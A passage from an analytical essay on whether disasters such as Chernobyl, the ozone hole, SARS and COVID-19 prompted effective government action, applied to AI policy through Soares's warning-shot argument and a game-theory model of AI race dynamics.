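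One global treaty did take effect, a convention on compensation for nuclear damage. It had lacked enough members since 1997, and Japan's decision to join brought it into force in April 2015. As with the 1986 conventions, officials had largely written this one before the accident.

Two differences between Fukushima and Chernobyl help explain the weaker response. Fukushima released much less radioactive material, most of which blew out over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries suffered little direct harm. The most obvious gap in international law had also closed by then. Japan informed the IAEA on the day of the accident, as the 1986 convention required, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety already covered plants in general terms. Governments may adopt fewer treaties after a second disaster because they are less concerned or because they have less left to agree on, but the defeat of the Swiss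 proposal shows that there was still something to agree on after Fukushima.

### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in a second reaction and can react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

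Eleven years of dispute followed. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted wider limits, arguing that nobody had observed the predicted ozone loss. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40 per cent in the southern spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century.

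Governments had begun working towards CFC controls before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, which makes the usual account, that the hole shocked them into acting, less certain. In March 1985, two months before publication, they signed a framework convention in Vienna under the UN Environment Programme. The convention required little beyond research and co-operation, but the same conference asked for negotiations on a protocol to control CFCs, and for a meeting to adopt it in 1987 if possible. That meeting took place in Montreal in 1987, as scheduled.

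When the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987, scientists did not yet know what had caused the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suggested unusual winds or the solar cycle. Aircraft flying from southern Chile made the decisive measurements that August and September, and the scientists announced their first results about two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had relied on global models of ozone loss and set Antarctica aside. The hole probably still helped by making the subject urgent to the public and to ministers, but that effect is hard to measure.

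The ozone hole's influence on the next stage is clearer. After scientists had established its cause and measured further ozone losses elsewhere, governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs altogether and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. The original protocol made this easier because it provided for regular scientific reviews and allowed members to tighten the limits. Countries have since eliminated about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances they were using in 1990.

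Industry also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. American companies feared that their own government would regulate them alone, which would help their European competitors. Substitutes existed for spray cans, but those for refrigerators were still several years from the market, and DuPont had said that it would develop them only if regulation created demand. The protocol therefore helped to bring about substitutes that people often describe as having been ready before it.

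### The conditions compared

The table applies the five conditions to these events. Chernobyl has two entries because governments accepted some proposals after the accident and rejected others.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl: notice and assistance | Chernobyl: mandatory standards | Fukushima | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
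| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: the cause of the hole was unproven |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, mostly in the future |
| Aligned interests | No: only some governments wanted a treaty | Yes | No | No | Largely, by 1987 |
| Available solution | Partly: the guidelines came later | Yes: the guidelines | Partly: voluntary standards | Yes: the Swiss proposal, from 2013 | Partly: some substitutes |
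| Binding result | None | Two conventions in 5 months | None; a looser convention in 1994 | No new global safety rule | Montreal Protocol in 28 months |

The two Chernobyl columns are the most useful comparison in the table. Both involved the same accident, fallout, agency and governments, and in both cases the IAEA had texts to start from. The main difference was how much each proposal would have burdened the countries that ran most of the reactors. Those countries accepted a duty to tell others about an accident but refused to let others judge whether their plants were safe.

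Four chosen cases can't establish general rules, however. As in many case studies of disasters, the selection favours events with famous outcomes and leaves out hundreds of lesser incidents that led to no negotiations. The cases also aren't independent, since three concern one industry and one agency, and each accident changed the conditions for the next.

Coincidence is another problem. A condition can look necessary if it was present in both successes, the 1986 conventions and the Montreal Protocol. Suppose that a condition has no effect on agreements and is present in half of all events. It will be present in both successes with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. If five such conditions are unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one passes this test by luck is

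1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

Two successes can rule out some claims of necessity, but they can't confirm any.

### Which conditions were necessary

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the ozone hole, so proof of the specific cause was not necessary. They did already have a well-supported theory of how CFCs destroy ozone. A government that wants to delay can always ask for more certainty, so clear attribution helps mainly by removing that excuse.

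States didn't need to suffer actual harm from across their borders before agreeing to act. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the main damage from ozone loss was still a forecast, and they had agreed on the Outer Space Treaty without suffering any such harm. In both cases, every government could expect to suffer from what others did, whereas after Three Mile Island, other governments could regard the problem as American.

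All four cases, including the failures, had an existing institution, so having one does not guarantee agreement. It probably explains much of the speed in 1986, when creating a new forum acceptable to both sides of the Cold War could have taken years. But states can sometimes agree quickly without relying on an existing institution. Supporters of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines negotiated it in about 14 months in 1996 and 1997, outside the established UN disarmament forum.

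In 1987 there was no complete technical solution for CFCs, but in both successes governments had a definite agreement that they could sign and improve later. Such an agreement is easier to produce than a finished remedy, and officials can prepare one before any accident happens.

Aligned interests come closest to distinguishing the successes from the failures. But treaties require consent, so anyone who infers interests from signatures will find that interests were aligned whenever a treaty succeeded. The claim is informative only if there is evidence of those interests from before the agreement. Some exists in these cases, including DuPont's 1986 statement and the declarations by Western and Soviet leaders in favour of nuclear power.

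A warning can also change governments' interests. Many governments rejected a convention on nuclear emergencies in 1984, but in 1986 they drafted one in less than four weeks. According to the GAO, Chernobyl changed their view that such a treaty would intrude on their own affairs. The disaster did not change the position of the most powerful of these governments on inspections.

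## Epidemics before and after COVID-19

Governments have had many more warnings from epidemics than from reactor accidents. Several Asian governments that suffered badly in one outbreak rebuilt their defences and used them in 2020. Most other governments changed little, and COVID-19 has so far led to a treaty that is not yet open for signature.

### SARS and the rules that followed

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not tell the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. That month an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. By July, when the WHO declared the outbreak over, SARS had infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Health workers could stop it partly because patients were most infectious once they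 were visibly ill. The outbreak was therefore a warning that a similar virus could be harder to stop if it spread before people felt sick.

China had broken no international rule by staying silent, because the International Health Regulations then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members had decided in 1995 to revise the regulations, but they made slow progress until SARS and finished in May 2005. Under the new version, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finding that an event may be an international emergency. The new version also lets the WHO act on unofficial reports, and it gave governments five years from 2007 to build a minimum capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks.

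The provision on unofficial reports proved useful in December 2019, when WHO staff learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources and asked China to explain. The deadline for building capacity was much less effective. By 2014 only 64 of 196 governments had told the WHO that they had met it. The regulations set no penalties for missing the deadline and provided no money to help poorer countries meet it.

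### What the worst-hit places changed

In Taiwan, SARS infected 346 people, and the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand patients and staff inside. The government then created a command centre that could direct several ministries in an epidemic. On 31 December 2019, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. Hong Kong, where SARS killed 299 people, set up a Centre for Health Protection in 2004. Singapore strengthened its quarantine law, organised family doctors into an emergency network and in 2019 opened a 330-bed hospital for infectious diseases.

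South Korea had only three SARS cases and no deaths. It founded a disease control agency in 2004 but was still badly unprepared in May 2015, when a traveller brought home Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus. The virus spread through crowded hospitals, which the government at first refused to name. It infected 186 people and killed 38.

The South Korean reforms dealt with what had gone wrong. A new procedure let regulators authorise tests in an emergency before full approval. The agency hired more investigators, who gained clearer powers to trace patients' movements from phone and bank-card records. In December 2019 officials rehearsed their response to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. In late January 2020 they asked companies to make tests for the new virus, and authorised the first on 4 February. By mid-March, laboratories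 had tested more than 250,000 people. South Korea therefore had all four parts of readiness, including practice.

### Whether the experience helped in 2020

The deaths that governments had reported by the end of 2020 are a rough test of the early response. The figures below are rounded.

| Place | SARS cases in 2003 | COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 346 | Under 1 |
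| Vietnam | 63 | Under 1 |
| Singapore | 238 | 5 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 20 |
| South Korea | 3 (and 186 MERS cases in 2015) | 20 |
| Canada | 251 | 400 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 5 |
| Japan | 0 | 25 |
| United States | 27 | 1,000 |

Four of the five places with large SARS outbreaks did very well against COVID-19, but Canada did not. SARS had killed 44 people there, and a judge who led an inquiry urged officials to take precautions without waiting for scientific proof. Ontario bought 55 million protective masks and then let them expire. New Zealand and Japan did well against COVID-19 with almost no experience of SARS. Experience of SARS was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well, although it may have helped.

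The economists Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou compared countries by their experience of SARS in 2003 and found that, where people had lived through it, both the public searched online for information about COVID-19 and the government acted sooner. In Hong Kong, Benjamin Cowling and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 adults between 20 and 23 January 2020, as the city was confirming its first cases. Three-quarters already wore masks when they went out, and by March 99 per cent did. The researchers also estimated that influenza transmission fell by 44 per cent after schools closed and people changed their behaviour.

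Neither study can separate the effect of remembering SARS from the effects of other things these places had in common. Many were close to China and had reason to distrust its first statements. Masks were already familiar, and several places were islands or had few land crossings to close. Trust may matter more than any of these factors. A study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found that infection rates were lower where trust was higher, but had no meaningful relation to scores for pandemic preparedness. If the relation with trust was causal, raising trust between citizens everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 per cent.

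South Korea's testing is the best evidence that a warning helped, because each step from the warning to the response can be traced. MERS exposed a shortage of tests, the government changed the rule that had caused it, and officials used the new rule five years later. It's much harder to say how many lives this saved. Experience with earlier outbreaks also didn't prevent every later problem. In early 2022, a new variant killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong within a few months, most of them elderly and not fully vaccinated.

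### Ebola and the missing $30 billion

In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola, a virus that often kills about half the people it infects. The WHO declared an international emergency only in August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300.

Afterwards, the WHO created an emergencies programme and a fund it could draw on at once. In 2017 governments and foundations launched a coalition to pay for vaccines against epidemic diseases, and it later helped to finance some of the first COVID-19 vaccines. Outside experts also began to assess countries' defences, but only when those countries invited them, and governments agreed on no new binding rules.

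COVID-19 was a far larger shock, but it still did not lead Congress to fund the preparedness plan proposed by the White House. In March 2021 President Biden proposed spending $30 billion on preparedness over four years. Congress reduced the sum in negotiations, then left it out of the Inflation Reduction Act, the law that came out of his spending plans in August 2022. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated that the pandemic would cost the country $16 trillion. At that cost, the $30 billion would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.2 percentage points.

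Supporters of the plan had enough contacts in the administration to get it into the proposal, but apparently too few voters behind them to protect it once Congress had to choose what to cut. Congress did approve smaller sums and, in December 2022, a permanent White House office for pandemics.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. To finish it, they had to postpone the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, which reproduces a WHO statement of May 2026, explains that countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete.

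The dispute is over what a country should receive in return for sharing samples of a dangerous virus. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Developing countries now want users of samples and genetic sequences to sign enforceable contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Countries could not then ask a company for vaccines in return, because they would not know it had used a sequence.

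Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, although WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes progress and repeats the new target of May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* lists three more rounds, in January, February and March. Even if these succeed, the agreement can take effect only after 60 ratifications, more than seven years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

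The United States will probably not take part in the agreement. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article hostile to it, reports that the US withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026 and that the country has rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations that other members adopted in 2024. Those amendments are so far a more tangible result of COVID-19 than the agreement, because they are already in force in most countries.

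The conventions that followed Chernobyl required little of the countries that ran reactors. The pathogen annex calls for one group of countries to give up control of samples and another to give up vaccines during an emergency, when their own citizens will be demanding them. That conflict remains even though COVID-19 damaged every country.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, used COVID-19 to argue that warning shots would not do much to make governments act well on AI. So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, to give the name he posts under, concentrates on gain-of-function research. Such experiments alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. The term also covers much harmless work, and the dispute concerns the most dangerous part. His argument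 has four premises:

1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
2. Restricting dangerous gain-of-function research is much easier than restraining AI. Few scientists do it, governments pay for much of it, and hardly anyone profits from it. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.
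3. People who tried to get the research restricted achieved almost nothing.
4. Governments that fail at an easier task after such a warning will probably fail at a harder one.

He says he had been telling colleagues since early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. This strengthens the argument, because he proposed the test before he knew the result. The argument is aimed only at people who think government action is necessary and expect a warning shot to bring it about.

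The first premise is true of the damage, but the pandemic's relevance to laboratory research is disputed. Some experts think the virus may have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think it passed to people from animals. If it came from animals, it was a warning about pandemics in general, but governments could learn little from it about gain-of-function research. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies replies that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. This is a good argument for a ban, but it is less useful for predicting how governments would respond to an AI disaster whose cause was clear.

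An earlier episode suggests how much a clear cause matters. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes three accidents at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Dozens of staff may have been exposed to anthrax, six forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storeroom, and a laboratory shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. In July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a careful assessment of gain-of-function research. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement. A few months later the Obama administration stopped new funding for such research on influenza and certain coronaviruses.

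Nobody had died in those accidents, yet they led to a tougher restriction within months than COVID-19 did in its first two years. It was clear which laboratories were at fault, the government was responsible for them, and critics already had a proposal. The size of a warning is therefore a poor guide to the response, which weakens the fourth premise. But the episode was only a limited success for warning shots, because the pause ended in 2017, when a committee began reviewing proposals one at a time.

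The second premise is right about money and power, but writing a good rule has been harder than it suggests. The 2014 pause also halted some work on ordinary seasonal flu. Undark reports that one team applied in February 2022 to study mutations already present in nature. Reviewers rejected the application in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. AI regulators would have similar trouble separating dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

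### Replies to Soares

Kokotajlo answered that COVID-19 is only one case. Governments are large and uneven, so they can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He thought this left perhaps a 10 per cent hope that they would behave sensibly about AI.

A simple rule shows how little one case should count. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often governments respond well to warnings and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After s good responses in n cases, the expected chance of a good response next time is

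(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance of success is 1/2 with no cases and 1/3 after one failure. Readers of Soares's essay offered three successes as counterexamples: repairing computers before the year 2000, searching for asteroids and securing Soviet nuclear weapons. Adding these raises the chance to 4/6, or about 67 per cent. This assumes that all four cases are equally relevant to AI, and people can get almost any answer by choosing which cases to include.

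The Soviet weapons are a useful example because governments acted before a disaster. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the US Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle its weapons. Over the next two decades the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. But the new governments wanted the money, and no American industry stood to lose from the programme. One reader of Soares's essay recalled research by Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Many people do want AI, so it would probably be harder to ban.

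Soares's defenders also argue that making AI safe is harder than anything governments have yet achieved, so past successes are not enough. On this view, the pandemic tested whether people worried about catastrophic risks could get a government to perform better than usual, and they could not.

However, those people were new to politics. Soares considered that his allies might have more influence once they were older and more senior, but asked why sensible advisers should be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021. A reader replied that Californian campaigners for more housing achieved little at first and began to win major changes about ten years later. Campaigners in other fields often allow six to ten years for a major law, and by that standard Soares was judging the response to COVID-19 too early.

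Governments might also handle AI well if it requires something they already know how to do, such as paying for computing power or imposing sanctions on a rival. But this skill helps only if they apply it to the right task, and another reader pointed out that a government that takes AI seriously in order to beat China may speed up the race.

Other critics said that Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a warning shot to work mainly by persuading AI companies and researchers to put more effort into safety. Two commenters estimated how likely this kind of success was. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 per cent, but gave an 80 per cent chance that one would lead to more caution and safety research, and a 70 per cent chance that this would then be enough. Multiplied together, his estimates give a chance below 5.6 per cent. Eli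 Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75 per cent. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people would have a good plan for it, 35 per cent that they could get the plan carried out, and 5 per cent that it would turn a disastrous future into a good one, which gives about 0.7 per cent overall. The two estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, but both are low, Larsen's mainly because he thought a warning shot unlikely and Lifland's mainly because he doubted that one would change the outcome.

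### What has changed since 2022

Soares's third premise is no longer true of the United States. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a stricter policy on dangerous research. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the riskiest experiments, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped 40 projects. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 rules. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

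The policy denies federal money to experiments in seven categories, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity, if the results could seriously harm society. It applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. An independent board will review borderline projects. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days to write detailed guidance, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned start.

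Scientists disagree about the policy. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The American Society for Microbiology says it will weaken the country's ability to deal with outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who helped to organise the 2014 meeting and has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be too lax or too strict. He made the remark in a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which adds that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease.

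It is also doubtful how much the pandemic contributed. Wain-Hobson writes in another essay, *Headwinds and harm*, that not much happened in the United States after COVID-19 until new leaders took over at the NIH in 2025. By then the politics had changed, although the evidence about the virus's origin was still inconclusive. The solution was much older, since Wain-Hobson traces most of the seven categories to a 2004 expert report. This fits Kingdon's account well. COVID-19 kept attention on the problem and brought the cause powerful supporters, who acted when they gained office.

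Other countries have not agreed on a common ban, though the American government has urged them to adopt limits like its own. The Pandemic Agreement does not prohibit gain-of-function research. American rules do cover foreign projects that use federal money. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the government on such research, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying experiments, a handful of them in the United States.

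The new policy therefore weakens Soares's argument but does not refute it. A government did restrict the research after the pandemic, so his 2022 phrase "approximately nothing" was too pessimistic as a forecast. But the restriction came six and a half years after the WHO declared an emergency, even though it had few opponents and little money was at stake. The method would also be hard to apply to AI. The United States restricted these experiments by refusing to pay for them, and would probably need a new law to stop privately funded ones. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so withdrawing public funding would hardly slow them.

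## Whether the response fits the larger danger and lasts

A government can respond to a warning and still be unprepared when the larger danger arrives. The response may have faded by then, or it may cover only the kind of event that prompted it. It may also have the wrong target, or even speed up the dangerous activity.

### Responses that fade

Flood insurance is a good way to measure how long people act on a warning. Ordinary American home policies exclude flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate cover, and the government has records of every policy. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied communities hit by major floods between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its earlier level a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no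 longer detect a difference from the earlier level.

Even the peak was low. If 20 of every 100 homes had insurance before a flood, a 9 per cent rise would bring the number to fewer than 22.

The price of insurance can't explain the pattern, because the government doesn't raise a home's premium after a flood. The new information a flood provides can't explain much of it either. Suppose a town has flooded in three of the past 50 years. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a flood next year is 4/52, or 7.7 per cent, and another flood raises it only to 5/53, or 9.4 per cent. A resident who remembers only the last ten years, all of them dry, starts at 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. The flood doubles her estimate to 2/12, or 16.7 per cent, and the estimate drops back once she has forgotten the flood. Gallagher found that purchases fitted a model with forgetting or incomplete information better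 than one in which people use the full record.

The evidence is mixed on whether purchases fall back because people forget floods or because they move away and are replaced by newcomers who never knew of them. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with high in-migration did not respond clearly differently from the rest. Television also affected purchases. Communities that had not flooded but shared a local television market with a flooded community increased their purchases by about a third as much as the flooded community did, whether or not the two had similar flood histories.

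A nine-year memory is adequate for frequent hazards but nearly useless for rare ones. If floods strike at random about once every six years, 78 per cent of them come within nine years of the previous one. If they strike about once every fifty years, only 16 per cent do.

Laws last longer than household decisions because they stay in force until repealed. But funding lapses unless governments renew it, and voters may give them little reason to do so. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with county votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points. Only direct payments to individuals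 had this effect, not money for clearing debris or repairing public buildings.

Spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. With statistical error, the range is about $3 to $27, and even $3 would make preparedness a good investment.

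Voters may not be as short-sighted as these results suggest. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports national surveys in which large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates for it. People often give survey answers that make them look good, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. In an earlier survey they cite, the median respondent divided $100 million almost equally between preparedness and relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that opposition to preparedness spending in that study came from lack of information about the benefits rather than lack of experience with disasters.

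The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief cheques follow disasters that everyone has seen on the news, but when a flood defence works, there is no disaster to report. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If this explanation is right, politicians could gain by publicising preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward even the largest projects, but they had no measure of how well publicised those projects were.

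### Preparing for the last event

Some responses last but prepare people only for a repeat of what has already happened. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. Both events in a pair hit the same area, on average 16 years apart. The paper rates how the severity of the hazard, the number of people and assets exposed, and their vulnerability changed from the first event to the second.

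Vulnerability had fallen in 80 per cent of the pairs of events, so most places had learned something. But in seven pairs the later event was much more severe than the earlier one, and probably beyond anything local people had experienced. Six of those seven later events did more harm than the earlier ones, and none did less.

In 2014, Malmö in Sweden had rainfall expected about once in 135 years, while the rainfall that caused its flood a few years earlier was expected once in 24 years. The water overwhelmed the sewers, and damage rose from about €6 million in the earlier flood to €66 million. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam to its water supply and developed plans to limit demand. The drought that began in 2015 lasted four years and nearly emptied the reservoirs.

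These cases show that protection built to a fixed standard may stop working once an event exceeds it. The measures may still have helped, since a larger flood would normally do more harm and Cape Town might have run out of water sooner without its dam.

Protection can even make the rare event worse by encouraging people to build behind it. If a town of 1,000 houses floods completely once every 20 years, it loses an average of 50 houses a year. A levee that fails only once a century reduces the average to ten. If the town then grows to 8,000 houses because people feel safe, the average rises to 80, and each flood destroys eight times as many houses as before.

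In two pairs, the later flood did less harm although it was somewhat more severe. One pair was on the Danube in Germany and Austria, where governments spent about €3.6 billion on flood management between 2002 and 2013. The later flood's peak flow was about 30 per cent higher at one gauge, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.3 billion. The other pair was in Barcelona, where damage fell by about 90 per cent between floods in 1995 and 2018. Barcelona is the weaker example because the later rain was spread over 21 hours instead of four, which may have made it easier to drain. Kreibich and colleagues credit better co-operation between agencies, heavy investment and improved warnings in both places. Neither later flood was far outside past experience.

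Small events can also lower people's idea of the worst that could happen. The geographer Robert Kates studied people living on American flood plains in the early 1960s and concluded that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses residents thought worth worrying about. A minor flood could therefore make them take floods seriously but expect only minor ones. A mild AI incident could have the same effect, especially if the rules written after it covered only the tools and type of model involved.

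Planners can avoid this by working from what is possible instead of what they remember. Congress chose to search for asteroids 140 metres across because scientists had calculated the damage they could do, although nobody had recorded such an impact. Meteorologists can search large sets of simulated weather for storms worse than any on record. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* reviews such methods and argues for longer-term changes as well as stronger infrastructure and faster emergency responses. For AI, planners would need a credible account of failures that nobody has seen, which is harder to produce than a simulated storm.

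### The wrong target

After a shock, politicians may act against something that had little to do with it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Al-Qaeda had carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 from its base in Afghanistan, and the official commission on the attacks later found no evidence that Iraq had helped with them. But some members of the American government already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and Congress had made regime change in Iraq official policy in 1998.

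The September 11 attacks made a war with Iraq politically possible, though they provided little new evidence about Iraq. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, about seven in ten Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the attacks. The US government also responded in ways that fitted the danger better, by attacking al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and requiring stronger cockpit doors on airliners. One shock can therefore produce both suitable and unsuitable policies, depending on which plans are ready and who is in power.

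Yudkowsky and Soares draw some hope from this, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor disaster caused by a much weaker AI system to get the ban passed. This is possible, but people who wanted to build more powerful AI for defence could use the same disaster to support their case. A policy that depends on a misleading account of an incident can also lose support when investigators correct the account. American support for the Iraq war fell sharply after no weapons of mass destruction were found, although the long and costly occupation contributed too.

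A new priority can also take money from an older one. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. They attribute the fall to the shift towards terrorism. Including grants to fire departments, total preparedness spending rose to $3.55 per person, and some of the equipment bought with those grants was useful in natural disasters. But the government spent less on reducing damage from floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, even though the September 11 attacks had not made those hazards less dangerous.

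### When a warning speeds up a race

A warning may fail to slow a race even if everyone understands it correctly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy human-level AI. It uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a safe system.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that the system is safe.
- D is the damage that each rival suffers if it is unsafe.
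- S is the share of the prize that goes to the rival who comes second.

The expected payoffs to the leader, L, and the follower, F, are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both rivals suffer the damage, whichever of them deploys the system. When a player compares leading with following, D therefore cancels out:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

For example, suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Let V be 100, I be 5 and π be 0.6. The next table compares a shared damage of 200 with one of 400, as if a warning shot had doubled both rivals' estimates. In the last two rows, each player thinks its rival's system has only a 0.5 chance of being safe.

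| Beliefs about safety | Damage, D | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems equally safe | 200 | −25 | −80 | 55 |
| Both systems equally safe | 400 | −105 | −160 | 55 |
| Own system safer | 200 | −25 | −100 | 75 |
| Own system safer | 400 | −105 | −200 | 95 |

The leader expects a loss in every row, but would expect a larger one as the follower. The warning doesn't reduce the advantage of leading, and it increases that advantage if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Both players can hold that belief, although at most one can be right.

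This result depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy if it does not. If neither would, both could wait and avoid the damage. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys anyway, and let the payoff be zero if nobody deploys. Waiting is then worth q × F. With both systems equally safe and damage of 200, leading is better than waiting only if

−25 > −80q

or q is above 0.31. With damage of 400, q must be above 0.66. The warning now favours restraint, because a player who thinks there is an even chance that the rival will deploy would lead before the warning and wait after it. A player who puts that chance above about two-thirds would still lead, although the threshold goes on rising as the estimated damage grows.

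Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2025 RAND study by modelling the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* replies that in a race already under way, each side should expect the other to accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about q, which reliable monitoring could lower by showing that a rival is holding back or is far from ready. Near the end of the race, though, a player who learned from monitoring that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

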